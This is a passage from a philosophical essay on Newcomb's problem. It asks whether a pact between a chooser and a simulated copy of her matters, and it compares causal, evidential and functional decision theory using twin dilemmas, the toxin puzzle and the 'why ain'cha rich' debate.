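The formula also gives −$250 if the others never take one box. So "always take both boxes" is another rule that nobody has a causal reason to leave, although it yields $1,000 instead of $1 million. Cooper and colleagues explain why this can happen. Suppose the world depends on a chooser only through exact copies of her, and she weights each position by how many instances of her she expects to find there. Then CDT always allows her to keep the rule she would have chosen in advance, as the economists Michele Piccione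 and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. But CDT may also allow her to keep worse rules.

### What is left for the pact

If the causal view is right and the predictor runs one simulation, the pact is unnecessary. Each party takes one box for her own causal reasons, so both do what the pact requires, but not because of it.

An agreement can help slightly more under a majority vote, because each party's causal reason then depends on what she expects the others to do. If all four expect one another to take both boxes, they will, and an agreement could move them to the better rule of taking one. It wouldn't need enforcing, since nobody gains by breaking it once the others follow it. But the parties would rarely need an agreement. Each already has a causal reason to take one box as long as she thinks each of the others independently has a slightly more than 1 in 6,000 chance of doing so.

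The causal case for one-boxing fails when the copies are certain to agree. Neal says that a predictor would have no reason to run several identical simulations, but a cautious one might do so to check its equipment. If nobody randomises and no simulation malfunctions, the three votes are always unanimous, so no copy ever has the deciding vote. Each party then expects to gain the real chooser $250 by taking both boxes, and if all of them do so, she gets $1,000. Cooper and colleagues note that their version of CDT works badly when the chooser can't randomise. Here all four parties want the same person to be rich, and an agreement to take one box would make her a millionaire, yet each of them has a causal reason to break it.

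## The correlation view: copies that decide alike need no agreement

CDT recommends taking both boxes even when a chooser and her three copies are certain to decide alike. Some writers think this is plainly wrong, and that the likeness between the choosers gives each a reason to take one box. On their view, nobody needs to promise anything, because if the copies decide as the real chooser does, she does everything the pact could require by deciding to take one box.

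### Twins in separate rooms

Philosophers usually test this view on a prisoner's dilemma between twins, where both can win money and each knows who she is. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason the same way. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

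These sums come from Lewis's 1979 paper. Some people would leave the thousand because the predictor is reliable, and some would cooperate because their partner is like them. Lewis thought both groups held "one opinion in two guises", and he rejected that opinion in both cases.

Not everyone accepts that the problems are the same. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some cases of either problem are also cases of the other. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against a challenge from José Luis Bermúdez. One clear difference with a simulated copy is that nobody pays the copy, so only one of the two side-by-side problems is left. But the copy's choice still decides whether the real chooser finds the million, so an argument from likeness that applies to the twins should apply to her too.

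### Hofstadter's twenty letters

In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reports trying the dilemma on twenty friends. He asked each to send him a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, without consulting the others. He would then play that letter against each of the other nineteen. Two Cs earned $3 each and two Ds earned $1 each. If the letters differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would make $57 if all twenty sent C, and $19 if all sent D.

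Hofstadter expected the players to cooperate. If reasoning alone settles the question, he argued, everyone who reasons well must reach the same answer, just as two children in different states both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So all the players will send the same letter, and each only has to ask which letter it would be better for everyone to send. Hofstadter called people who think this way *superrational*.

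Five of the first seven friends he mentions defected, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over it. He wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it, because nothing he did would affect what anybody else did.

The replies suggest that twenty clever friends are poor substitutes for copies, but they don't refute Hofstadter, since his argument was about ideal reasoners. The argument also has a gap. Even if all good reasoners reach the same answer, that answer could be D, and a causal decision theorist would say it is. To reach C, Hofstadter needs each player to choose as though she were choosing for everyone. In the Alignment Forum's entry on superrationality, Demski describes this as reasoning as if you controlled the other player's policy, and notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it.

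### Making sure of something without causing it

The philosopher John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), defended the step that Nagel couldn't take. He imagined crossing a plain, coming to what looks like a gigantic mirror, and feeling flesh when he pushes against it. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and he is touching his double. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws a stone at another bird. By throwing his own stone, he can make certain of the second throw, even though the double's arm causes it. Leslie called this relation *quasi-causation*. It works in both directions, so the double also makes certain of what Leslie does.

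In his version of Newcomb's problem, Professor Laplace has a computer model of the chooser that runs faster than she does, so it has already faced a simulated pair of boxes. If the chooser now takes the visible thousand, she quasi-causes the model to have taken its own thousand earlier, which is the only strange step. The professor saw the model take the thousand and therefore left the opaque box empty, which is ordinary causation.

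Leslie answers the dominance argument with the case of an actor who tries to imitate you. You each press a button to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and he occasionally presses the wrong one. You do better by defecting, whether he cooperates or defects. Yet it would be foolish to choose on that basis, because your choice causes his and almost settles which one he makes. Leslie thinks it would be just as foolish with a replica that moves as you do.

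CDT also recommends cooperating with the actor, since he responds to what you do, so a two-boxer can agree about the actor and still disagree about the replica. The replica doesn't respond to you, and the two sides dispute whether that should matter. Leslie's case relies on the claim that someone who wants a distant bird dead, and can guarantee its death by throwing a stone, has no practical reason to care whether the guarantee is causal.

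He held, however, that an act can ensure that a replica behaves the same way, if similar causes produce both behaviours, but can't ensure the causes themselves. If one gene led people both to smoke and to develop a disease, your decision to smoke wouldn't tend to give your identical twin the disease. Likewise, the career Nozick's would-be scholar chooses can't make S his father.

The replica doesn't have to be perfect. Leslie compares two computers that each model him wrongly 8% of the time, one because its electricity supply is irregular and the other because its replica of him is crude. He sees no difference between them that should affect his choice.

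### Two programs with the same inputs

In *Can you control the past*, Joe Carlsmith imagines twins who are certain to make the same choice. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy you, move the copy far away, and give both of you identical inputs, down to the whiteboard and markers in the room. Each of you can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

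Whatever you write on your whiteboard also appears on your copy's. Carlsmith imagines a prize of ten million dollars for making the two boards differ. You would never win it, because the copy would try every trick you tried, at the same moment.

CDT recommends taking the thousand. If you start out 99% sure that the copy will take its thousand too, the expected value under CDT is $10,000 for sending the million and $11,000 for taking the thousand. One-boxing and two-boxing have the same two values in Newcomb's problem if you start out 99% sure that the opaque box is empty.

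Carlsmith objects that if you send the million, you receive $1,000,000, not $10,000, because the copy sends a million as well. The $10,000 figure comes from giving nearly all the weight to an outcome in which you send the money and the copy doesn't, which the set-up makes impossible. He concludes that CDT is wrong, though he is unsure what should replace it.

He also thinks that uncertainty about which copy you are doesn't make cooperation rational under CDT. The two programs are selfish, so neither has a causal reason to help the other even if it doesn't know which one it is. He would still cooperate if the copies could tell themselves apart, perhaps by a blue hat and a red one, as long as their choices remained closely enough linked. The correlation view therefore applies to the self-interested copies in Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends that they take both boxes, but if their choices are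 sure to match, each does far better by one-boxing.

### Evidence about the copy, or one computation in two places

For EDT, the likeness matters because the real chooser's act is evidence about her copy's. If she gives in and takes the thousand at the last moment, she learns that the copy has probably done the same. On this account, an agreement matters only if it changes how strong that evidence is.

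The pact could even do harm. Suppose the simulation stops once the copy has accepted the pact, and the predictor fills the box because of that acceptance. The real chooser remembers accepting the pact, so she already has good evidence that the box is full. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes. This is the tickle defence again, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that some versions of EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem generally because of it. For EDT to support the pact, the copy must also go through the moment of temptation.

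The second explanation is that the real chooser and the copy run the same computation, and her choice settles its result. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes a chooser called Andy, whose decision procedure runs once in the predictor's simulation and once in Andy himself. The procedure works out how good the world would be if its output were "one box" and if it were "both boxes", then returns the better output. It returns "one box" in both places, so the box is full when Andy opens it. Yudkowsky presents the theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality.

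The predictor could run a different procedure from Andy's that always gives the same answer, or one that only probably does. Yudkowsky represents the uncertain case with an extra variable for which procedure the predictor is using, and Andy still takes one box if there is a significant chance that the predictor's output matches his.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, keeps the main idea. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results if it occurred everywhere the function runs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Even if their designs differ, both will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems computing the same function *subjunctively depends* on that function.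 In the twin dilemma, the agent reasons that both twins will cooperate if this line of thought ends in cooperation, so she cooperates.

EDT and FDT give the same answers about the twins and the boxes, but they can differ when a correlation has a source other than a shared decision procedure. In one example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes cancer. On the standard reading, EDT advises against smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. FDT allows it because the lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision, and the risk of cancer is the same whatever the decision function outputs. Yudkowsky thinks this distinction answers Nozick's 1969 question to one-boxers about what makes Newcomb's problem different from cases about heredity. Leslie had drawn nearly the same distinction in 1991.

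If a single computation settles both choices, the real chooser can't make the pact with her copy and then break it alone. If her decision procedure leads her to agree and then take both boxes, it leads the copy to do the same, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. If she wavers in front of the boxes, the copy has already wavered in the same way, provided that the simulation ran that far.

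Choosing a rule instead of an act doesn't help by itself either. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, an agent who chooses the best policy but counts only physical causes has no reason to cooperate with her twin, because her policy doesn't physically cause his. FDT recommends cooperation because it treats the twin's policy as a logical consequence of her own. The pact is also an agreement about a rule, so it faces the same difficulty. Adopting the rule gives the real chooser no influence over the copy unless something already connects the two.

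An FDT agent also doesn't cooperate when the other agent's decision isn't connected to its own. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an FDT agent cooperates with its twin but defects against a CDT agent, which doesn't share its decision function. A promise from the CDT agent wouldn't connect their decisions.

EDT needs only a probability that the two parties will match, which makes it easy to apply to imperfect copies, but its defenders have to explain why the lesion case doesn't count against it. FDT handles the lesion case well but depends on an idea of logical consequence between decisions that nobody has fully worked out. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* points out that something like a formal theory of logical causality would be needed. The idea is easy to apply to two calculators doing the same sum, but it is much harder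 to say what a woman's choice to take one box logically implies about a rough model of her.

### The person and the algorithm

FDT also makes it less clear who the parties to a pact would be. In notes he sent to Carlsmith, Soares distinguished between a person and the decision algorithm that person uses. He imagined Omicron, a weaker predictor than the usual Omega, who can't foresee what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you will take one box. Omicron has examined only a small part of you. If she fills the box, Soares says, it is because "The Algorithm one-boxes", and he is just a person wrapped around that algorithm.

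On Soares's account, the algorithm controls what happens after each place where it runs, and it ran in Omicron's head before the box was filled. He doesn't claim that he personally controls the past. He and the model in Omicron's head don't control each other, any more than two people do when they work through the same simple game and reach the same answer. But if the predictor has copied his entire mind, he thinks "you" refers to both copies, and there is no further fact about which of them is really you.

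It is hard to find two parties to a pact, whether or not the predictor makes a complete copy of the chooser. With a predictor like Omicron, the real chooser's counterpart is a fragment of reasoning that has no hopes for the money. With a complete copy, Soares thinks there is only one of her, in two places. Carlsmith replied that if his algorithm also ran in a squid-like creature ten light years away, he would still feel as though he were controlling something else. They suspected they might disagree only about how to use the word "you". Soares also allowed that someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem brings much more of herself to the decision than he does, so she is closer to being the same thing as her algorithm.

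Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, gave another reason to identify the agent with the algorithm. A policy can determine which instances of an agent exist, as well as how they act. In one example, a grandfather decides to have children only if his grandchildren would one-box. In another, there are five rooms, numbered 1 to 5, and every copy writes the same whole number on a blackboard. A room contains a copy only if the room's number differs from the written number by at most one. If the algorithm writes 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it writes 5, there are copies only in rooms 4 and 5, and if it writes 7, there are none.

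The parties to an ordinary agreement exist before they make it. In Nesov's rooms, the number of parties depends on what they decide, so they can't meet first and then agree on a number. He concluded that the agent is better thought of as the algorithm that all the instances run than as one instance controlling the others. In the standard problem, the copy exists whatever it chooses, so his argument doesn't rule out a pact there. But anyone who accepts his view of the agent will think of the pact as one algorithm's decision.

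### Whether a correlation is enough

Lewis and Nagel both objected that, however closely two choices are linked, neither affects the other, so a chooser who takes only one box still gives up $1,000 she could have had.

Yudkowsky describes how a causal decision theorist might test the point by having an outside force, unknown to the predictor, press the one-box button for the chooser. If the predictor expected her to two-box, the box will be empty, as CDT implies. But the test shows what happens when something interferes with her action, and she wants to know what to expect when she decides for herself. If the real chooser decides to one-box by reasoning that her copy shares, the copy decides to one-box too.

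One of Carlsmith's readers thought that determinism ruled out too much. If the program is going to take the thousand, it is just as impossible for both copies to send the million as for them to make different choices. Yudkowsky had already accepted a version of this. Any deterministic agent who weighs her options has to imagine at least one that she logically can't take. But she doesn't know which one until she has decided, and she knows from the start that two perfect copies won't differ. It seems reasonable for her to leave out the outcomes where they differ and consider the rest. That makes the case for cooperating with a perfect copy very strong.

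If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, a mismatch between prediction and choice is unlikely but possible, so the causal decision theorist can consider it again. Soares replies that any decision problem can be split into cases. When the predictor is wrong, everyone agrees about what to do. When it is right, the only possible results are $1,000,000 and $1,000. He argues that because the rival theories agree about how to combine cases, they can disagree only about what to do when the predictor is perfect. He calls this a theorem, though he has only jotted down what looks to him like a proof.

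A causal decision theorist has good grounds for refusing to split the problem by whether the predictor is right. She can safely reason case by case only if her act doesn't affect which case she is in. Here it does, because if the box is full, taking one box makes the predictor right and taking both makes it wrong. By assuming in advance that the predictor is right, Soares assumes a link between act and forecast that the causal decision theorist doesn't accept as a reason to act.

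Yudkowsky also objects that CDT can lead a chooser to act on a mistaken probability. Suppose the predictor has filled the box on 63 of the last 100 occasions, and a causal agent concludes that it is 63% likely to be full. He might then press a third button, which takes both boxes and bets $100 at generous odds that the opaque box is full. He would probably lose the bet, since a good predictor leaves the box empty for people who press that button. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that a causal agent who foresees his own choice would also foresee the empty box. The mistake comes from ignoring one's own plans, and a causal agent who considered them would decline the bet and still take both boxes.

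Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, approaches the dispute from outside. He asks which theory a policy-maker should teach people if the aim is to make them as rich as possible on average. In his model the chooser's act can't affect the forecast, but her decision theory can, perhaps because it shows in her body language or brain activity. Let *Δ* be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. Assuming the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, people do better with EDT when

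*Δ* > $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

If a predictor would be right with probability *R* whichever theory people learned, *Δ* is 2*R* − 1, and the condition becomes *R* > 0.5005. This is the same threshold as Lewis's, but he used conditional beliefs, while *Δ* measures a causal effect. The two can differ. A predictor that used only age, sex and education might have an excellent record, but teaching the chooser a new theory wouldn't change its forecast, so *Δ* would be zero and CDT would do better. If the predictor instead simulated the chooser accurately after she had learned the theory, *Δ* would be close to one.

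Sjölander's agents act independently of one another, so his model doesn't cover twins or pacts. It does find a causal benefit in being the sort of person who takes one box, but a two-boxer can accept that and still take the extra thousand. In his equation, the chooser's winnings are the sum of two terms, $1,000,000 if the forecast was one-boxing and $1,000 if she takes both boxes. Her decision theory can influence both terms, but by the time she chooses, only the second can still change.

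## The two-boxer's view: an agreement does not hold the later chooser

Suppose the real chooser has accepted the pact. She has decided that she and her copy should both take only the opaque box, and has resolved to do her part. By the time she stands in front of the boxes, the copy has already kept or broken the pact, and the predictor has filled the opaque box or left it empty accordingly. Whatever the copy did, she will be $1,000 richer if she breaks the pact than if she keeps it.

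The copy's part is over by the time the later chooser acts, so it can't check what she does, punish her, or be hurt if she breaks the agreement. Keeping an expensive promise normally benefits the person it was made to, but the thousand dollars she leaves behind stays with the predictor.

A chooser who thinks she might be the copy but wants money only for herself also gains by breaking the pact, though her average gain is then $500. If she wants the real chooser to be rich whether or not she is the copy, she doesn't need the pact.

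A two-boxer can agree that if she is going to break the pact, her copy, which reasons as she does, probably broke it too. Suppose 1,000 people make the pact and 600 keep it. If the predictor is right about 99% of the keepers and 99% of the breakers, 594 keepers and four breakers find the million. Someone who knows only that she has made the pact should therefore think it 59.8% likely that the opaque box contains the million. If she then realises that she is going to take both boxes, she should lower that figure to 1%. The two-boxer accepts all of this, but leaving the second box behind wouldn't put the million in the opaque one.

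### Resolving to take one box

In Newcomb's problem as Neal describes it, the chooser has ample time, with pencil and paper, to reconsider and perhaps change her mind after the predictor has filled the boxes. She may also have considered the question before the predictor examined her, but Neal thinks the chance to reconsider is crucial because that earlier thinking might have causally influenced the forecast. A resolution she makes in front of the boxes is too late to influence it. The resolution is at most evidence of what she will do, and she can still do otherwise.

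*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) is about how little a resolution can achieve. In it, a billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you don't have to drink it to keep the money. You can see in advance that, by the afternoon, drinking it could only make you ill, so it is hard to form the intention at all. As midnight approaches, Kavka has you grit your teeth and mutter "I will drink that toxin" over and over, which isn't the same as intending to drink it.

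Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, says that Newcomb's problem and Kavka's toxin puzzle both show that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. A popular explanation of Kavka's puzzle, which *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* lists among its "false starts", is that reasons for an intention must also be reasons for the act, and the million offered for the intention isn't a reason to drink. Whether or not that explains the puzzle, the pact has the same weakness. The prospect of a full box is an excellent reason to be someone who will keep the pact, but it gives the real chooser no reason to keep it once the predictor has finished.

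In one respect, the pact is harder to profit from than the billionaire's offer. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, but a predictor that runs its simulation to the end pays according to what the copy does. If the copy sincerely accepts the pact and then takes both boxes, it earns the real chooser nothing.

Some philosophers think it is rational to drink. *On the Rationalist* (2009) examines a "Rationalist Solution", on which the intention to drink is rational because of its expected results. This solution succeeds only if the reason for drinking outweighs all the reasons against it. Similarly, a defender of the pact must show that the reason to keep it outweighs the thousand dollars.

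Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that even a causal decision theorist should drink the toxin and take one box. His models include how a person's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her actions. Neal reports that Spohn treats the decision as made before the prediction, because thinking about the boxes later only reveals a view the chooser already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a different conclusion. They can, but Spohn could reply that the tendency to reconsider was also there beforehand. If Spohn is right, though, the causes of the chooser's own act make one-boxing rational, and she doesn't need an agreement with anyone.

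### Redundant or useless

The real chooser's choice and her copy's are either certain to match or able to differ. If they are certain to match, she can't break the pact while her copy keeps it, so she doesn't need protection against that. Whether or not the match gives her a reason to take one box, a promise gives her no further reason.

If the choices can differ, the pact doesn't stop either party from defecting. The real chooser still has the same causal reason to take both boxes as she had before she agreed.

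The dilemma remains even if the copy is imperfect and its choice matches the chooser's 99 times in 100. Any reason she has to one-box comes from their likeness, which existed before the pact. When their choices differ, the pact doesn't protect her.

This argument has a gap, however. Two perfect copies are certain to make the same choice, but that choice could be one box or two. If they would both have taken two boxes without the pact, and both take one with it, the pact has made a difference.

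### What an agreement could change

Agreements are useful when several rules would work and the parties only need to settle on one. Suppose the predictor offered a red box and a blue box, both opaque, and put the million in whichever one the copy picked. An understanding that both will pick red, perhaps because the instructions mention it first, would help them, and neither would have a reason to break it. An agreement can help in the majority vote among several simulations for the same reason.

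The standard problem differs because the visible $1,000 gives self-interested parties a causal reason to abandon any rule except taking both boxes.

A shared plan might also make the copy and the real chooser more alike. Suppose that without a plan their choices would match only half the time, so that the expected values under EDT are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. If a plan raised the predictor's accuracy to 90% for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the values would be $900,000 and $101,000, and the plan would have changed EDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

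It isn't enough for the plan to make both parties reliable, though. Suppose each keeps it with a probability of 95%, independently of the other. Their choices then match 90.5% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The box is 95% likely to be full whatever the real chooser does, so EDT values one-boxing at $950,000 and two-boxing at $951,000. The pact matters under EDT only if her breaking it is a sign that the copy broke it too. That depends on whether they respond to temptation in the same way, and agreeing to resist it doesn't make their responses more alike.

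The pact could also work on people with strong scruples. If the real chooser would pay more than $1,000 to avoid breaking her word, she has an ordinary causal reason to keep it, and her copy presumably shares her scruples. Neal rules this out by specifying that people in Newcomb's problem care only about the money they get. Real people care about other things too, so a pact might well change what some of them do. But it's less clear that anybody ought to feel guilty about breaking a promise to a simulation that has already finished.

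### Bargaining with an earlier self

A person who makes a deal with her own future self is in a similar position. In "Negotiating with myself", a 2016 essay for the London School of Economics, the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines that you are considering a conference in a beautiful city. You want to go and spend the evenings working, but you expect that once there you will prefer cocktails by the beach. You would rather stay at home than go and give in. But even your tempted later self would rather go and work than not go at all. Both selves would therefore gain from a deal in which the earlier one makes the trip and the later one works in the evenings.

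Thoma compares this to David Hume's example of two farmers whose crops need harvesting at different times. Both do better if they help each other, but the one who gets help first may be tempted not to return it. Some philosophers argue that self-interest favours a disposition to keep such agreements, and others appeal to fairness. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that one of these arguments works for the farmers, but doubts that it applies to one person at two times.

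If your past self counts as somebody else, she never consulted you, because you didn't exist yet. It is as if a neighbour harvested your field unasked while you napped. You might return the favour, but you wouldn't owe it. If your past self is you, you have changed your mind about the value of self-restraint, and people are normally free to revise their plans when that happens. Thoma compares this to a neighbour who has come to despise you and no longer wants your help.

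The objection about consultation applies fairly well to the copy, which chose without hearing from the real chooser, although the real chooser, unlike the napping farmer, did accept the same terms by her own reasoning. The objection about changing one's mind doesn't apply. The real chooser wants money as much as she ever did, and her position is more like that of Hume's farmer once her own crop is in.

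The real chooser has even less reason to keep the deal than that farmer. The farmer knows that she got help, whereas the real chooser doesn't know whether the copy took one box. The other farmer will also lose part of a harvest if nobody comes, while the copy loses nothing, so it's hard to say whom the real chooser would be treating unfairly by breaking the deal. It might still have been wise for her, before the predictor examined her, to become a person who keeps such pacts, but that is a question about commitments made in advance.

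### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who keep the pact usually go home with a million dollars, and people who break it usually go home with a thousand. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers about this difference by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the opaque box was already empty when they chose. He agreed with Allan Gibbard and William Harper that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich.

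Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept this too, but found that they don't have to. He imagined a predictor that leaves a million only for people it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice were two-boxing, then two-boxing would be strong evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it and it wouldn't be irrational. The same contradiction follows if the choice is one-boxing. If the options were tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave a million. But then two-boxing would be better by $1,000, so the options wouldn't be tied. So nobody could knowingly face such a problem, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

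Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* defends Lewis's reply with a variant called Bluecomb, in which the opaque box contains $1 million if an observer judged that you have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to one-box and green-eyed people happen to two-box, the one-boxers will be much richer. But they are rich because of their eye color, and each gave up $1,000 by one-boxing, so nobody would conclude that they chose well.

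Yudkowsky and Soares think such comparisons miss what is special about Newcomb's problem. A predictor that rewarded people for always choosing the alphabetically first option wouldn't make that a good way to decide. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision it expects, however people reach it, so in their view it punishes two-boxers, not rational agents. This makes a simulated decision seem much more relevant than eye colour. A two-boxer can still answer that, when she chooses, the copy's decision is as far beyond her control as the colour of her eyes.

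The argument therefore depends on which people it is fair to compare. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner where followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu while followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this isn't evidence for either theory. Schwarz would compare only people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and in that comparison two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers. He admits that he can't justify this comparison without assuming that his side is right, and thinks his opponents can't justify theirs either.

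Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, shows that the two-boxer's comparison is hard to state as a general test. His two-boxer, Chloe, first suggests that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more on average in the circumstances she expects to be in when she makes it. This test counts one-boxing as irrational, as she wants. But suppose that a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects her not to take. Whichever door she chooses, she expects $20 from it and would have expected $80 from the other, so the test counts both choices as irrational. Chloe has to look for a better way to equalise the opportunities, and eventually concludes that rational people create more wealth in the long run, whether or not they end up with more.

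Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the claim that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get the million. He starts from a type of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the free will debate. Jones votes for Obama. Unknown to Jones, a neurosurgeon called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain that looks for a pattern that must occur before Jones can choose McCain. If the pattern had appeared, Black would have made him choose Obama. Black never had to act, but many philosophers would say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

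Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern that has to precede pressing M, Black adds a million dollars whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that if Black's readiness to intervene removed an opportunity in the voting case, here it removed any opportunity to press M without getting the million. Jones could have pressed M, so he had an opportunity to get the million. A two-boxer can reject this argument by holding that Jones could have voted for McCain after all. The argument also requires that Black never miss anyone who presses M. If a simulation is wrong once in 100 times, some one-boxers get nothing, so the opportunity to one-box and get nothing remains.

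Causal decision theorists have also tried to turn the complaint against those who make it. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, so everybody has the same opportunities. You can take the box free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which you will do and set a light, which is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expected you to take it free, and off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expected you to pay. Otherwise, a second coin toss sets the light. You can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

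Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign of the cheque and a net gain of $3,000, while taking it free is worth about $2,667 under EDT. If the light is off, paying has an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box free has a certain loss of $4,000. So a follower of EDT who looks at the light pays for the box either way and loses $2,000 on average. She foresees this, so she instead pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box free whatever it shows and gains $1,000 on average.

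Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's example could be any of four different problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well in all of them. Weatherson, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), reports part of Ahmed's reasoning, which is that the comparison is unfair because the two choosers begin with different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one.

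He adds a case of his own, in which a demon tries to guess the result of a coin toss from the chooser's behaviour. EDT earns an average of 42 points in this game, and Gallow's version of CDT earns 127. But if one payoff drops from 400 to less than 60, EDT does better, even though that payoff is irrelevant to the only decision on which the theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that these comparisons show which theory it would have been best to adopt originally. But a chooser who is tempted to break the pact has to decide what to do now.

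*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) raises a different objection. It describes a single choice in which a person who follows CDT voluntarily loses money on average. Lewis's reply that two-boxers never had a chance at the million doesn't obviously answer this objection, because here the person loses money she already had.

### Shocks at Newcomb University

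*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a one-act play, makes fun of both theories. Professor Causey shows a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, around a building with electrical outlets that scan people's brains as they approach. Each outlet predicts whether the person will touch it. If it predicts that you will, touching it gives you a shock and not touching it gives you a slightly stronger one. If it predicts that you won't, you get no shock either way, and touching it plays a pleasant melody, though as far as Causey knows nobody has ever heard it. Touching is better whichever prediction was made, so Causey keeps putting his finger in and getting hurt, while children, cats and freshmen walk past unharmed.

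This is the "why ain'cha rich?" complaint with pain instead of money, and Elga's notes list several replies. Usually every outcome open to Causey includes a shock, so it is reasonable to choose the milder one. Someone who expects to pass many of these outlets should try to become a person who doesn't touch them, or find another job. Failing to do either may be a reason to criticize Causey, but it is not a reason to criticize CDT.

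A week later, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who wants Neutra to suffer as few shocks as possible and therefore prepares to fire a stun gun at her. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would do this and gave Neutra 20 shocks if it predicted she wouldn't. Shocking Neutra now is therefore evidence that she will have had one shock in total, and refraining is evidence that she has had 20. Neutra remembers what happened and tries to tell Evidentia, but Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears because, whatever she learned, she would see no point in shocking Neutra and would refrain, which would be evidence of the 20 shocks.

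The scene turns ridicule against EDT, but the complaint isn't quite the same. The people Evidentia shocks do suffer fewer shocks overall, just as one-boxers are richer. But she seems wrong to hurt somebody for the sake of a past she can't change, and to refuse to hear the truth about it.

Neutra decides that both professors are irrational. They point out that their situations have the same structure and ask her under which decision rule they would both be irrational. Elga agrees that the structure is the same but doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. He suspects that the details mislead us, perhaps because we can't help imagining that the outlets are ordinary ones and the device is just a smoke detector. He thinks that a full defence of either theory has to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting. A two-boxer can plausibly explain why the pact is tempting by pointing out that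 people usually make agreements with someone who will still be around to see whether they keep them.

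## Whether the predictor must contain a copy of you

A pact needs a second party, but Newcomb's problem requires only that the predictor forecast well. If it can do that without running a copy of the chooser, she would have nobody to make a pact with. She would also have no reason to suspect that she was a simulation, so the causal case for one-boxing would fail too.

### A choice that could depend on anything

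Aaronson calls predicting this one choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can also predict everything else about the chooser. If he is right, a reliable predictor must run a copy of the chooser.

A reader called Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes the chooser will take, not her inner feelings, and that a small part of her brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied by comparing this to the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given computer program will ever stop. Anyone who could solve it could also tell whether a program will ever reach a particular state, since a programmer can rewrite the program so that it stops only when it gets there. In the same way, the chooser can make her decision depend on any memory she likes.

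The comparison is a good guide to what a predictor would need to handle every possible chooser, but a predictor can have a good record with much less. No single method can determine whether every program halts, but many programs obviously do. Similarly, many people may be easy to predict because they choose by thinking about the money and one or two familiar arguments. Wolfgang later imagined that Aaronson's solution had become famous. The predictor would then only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it.

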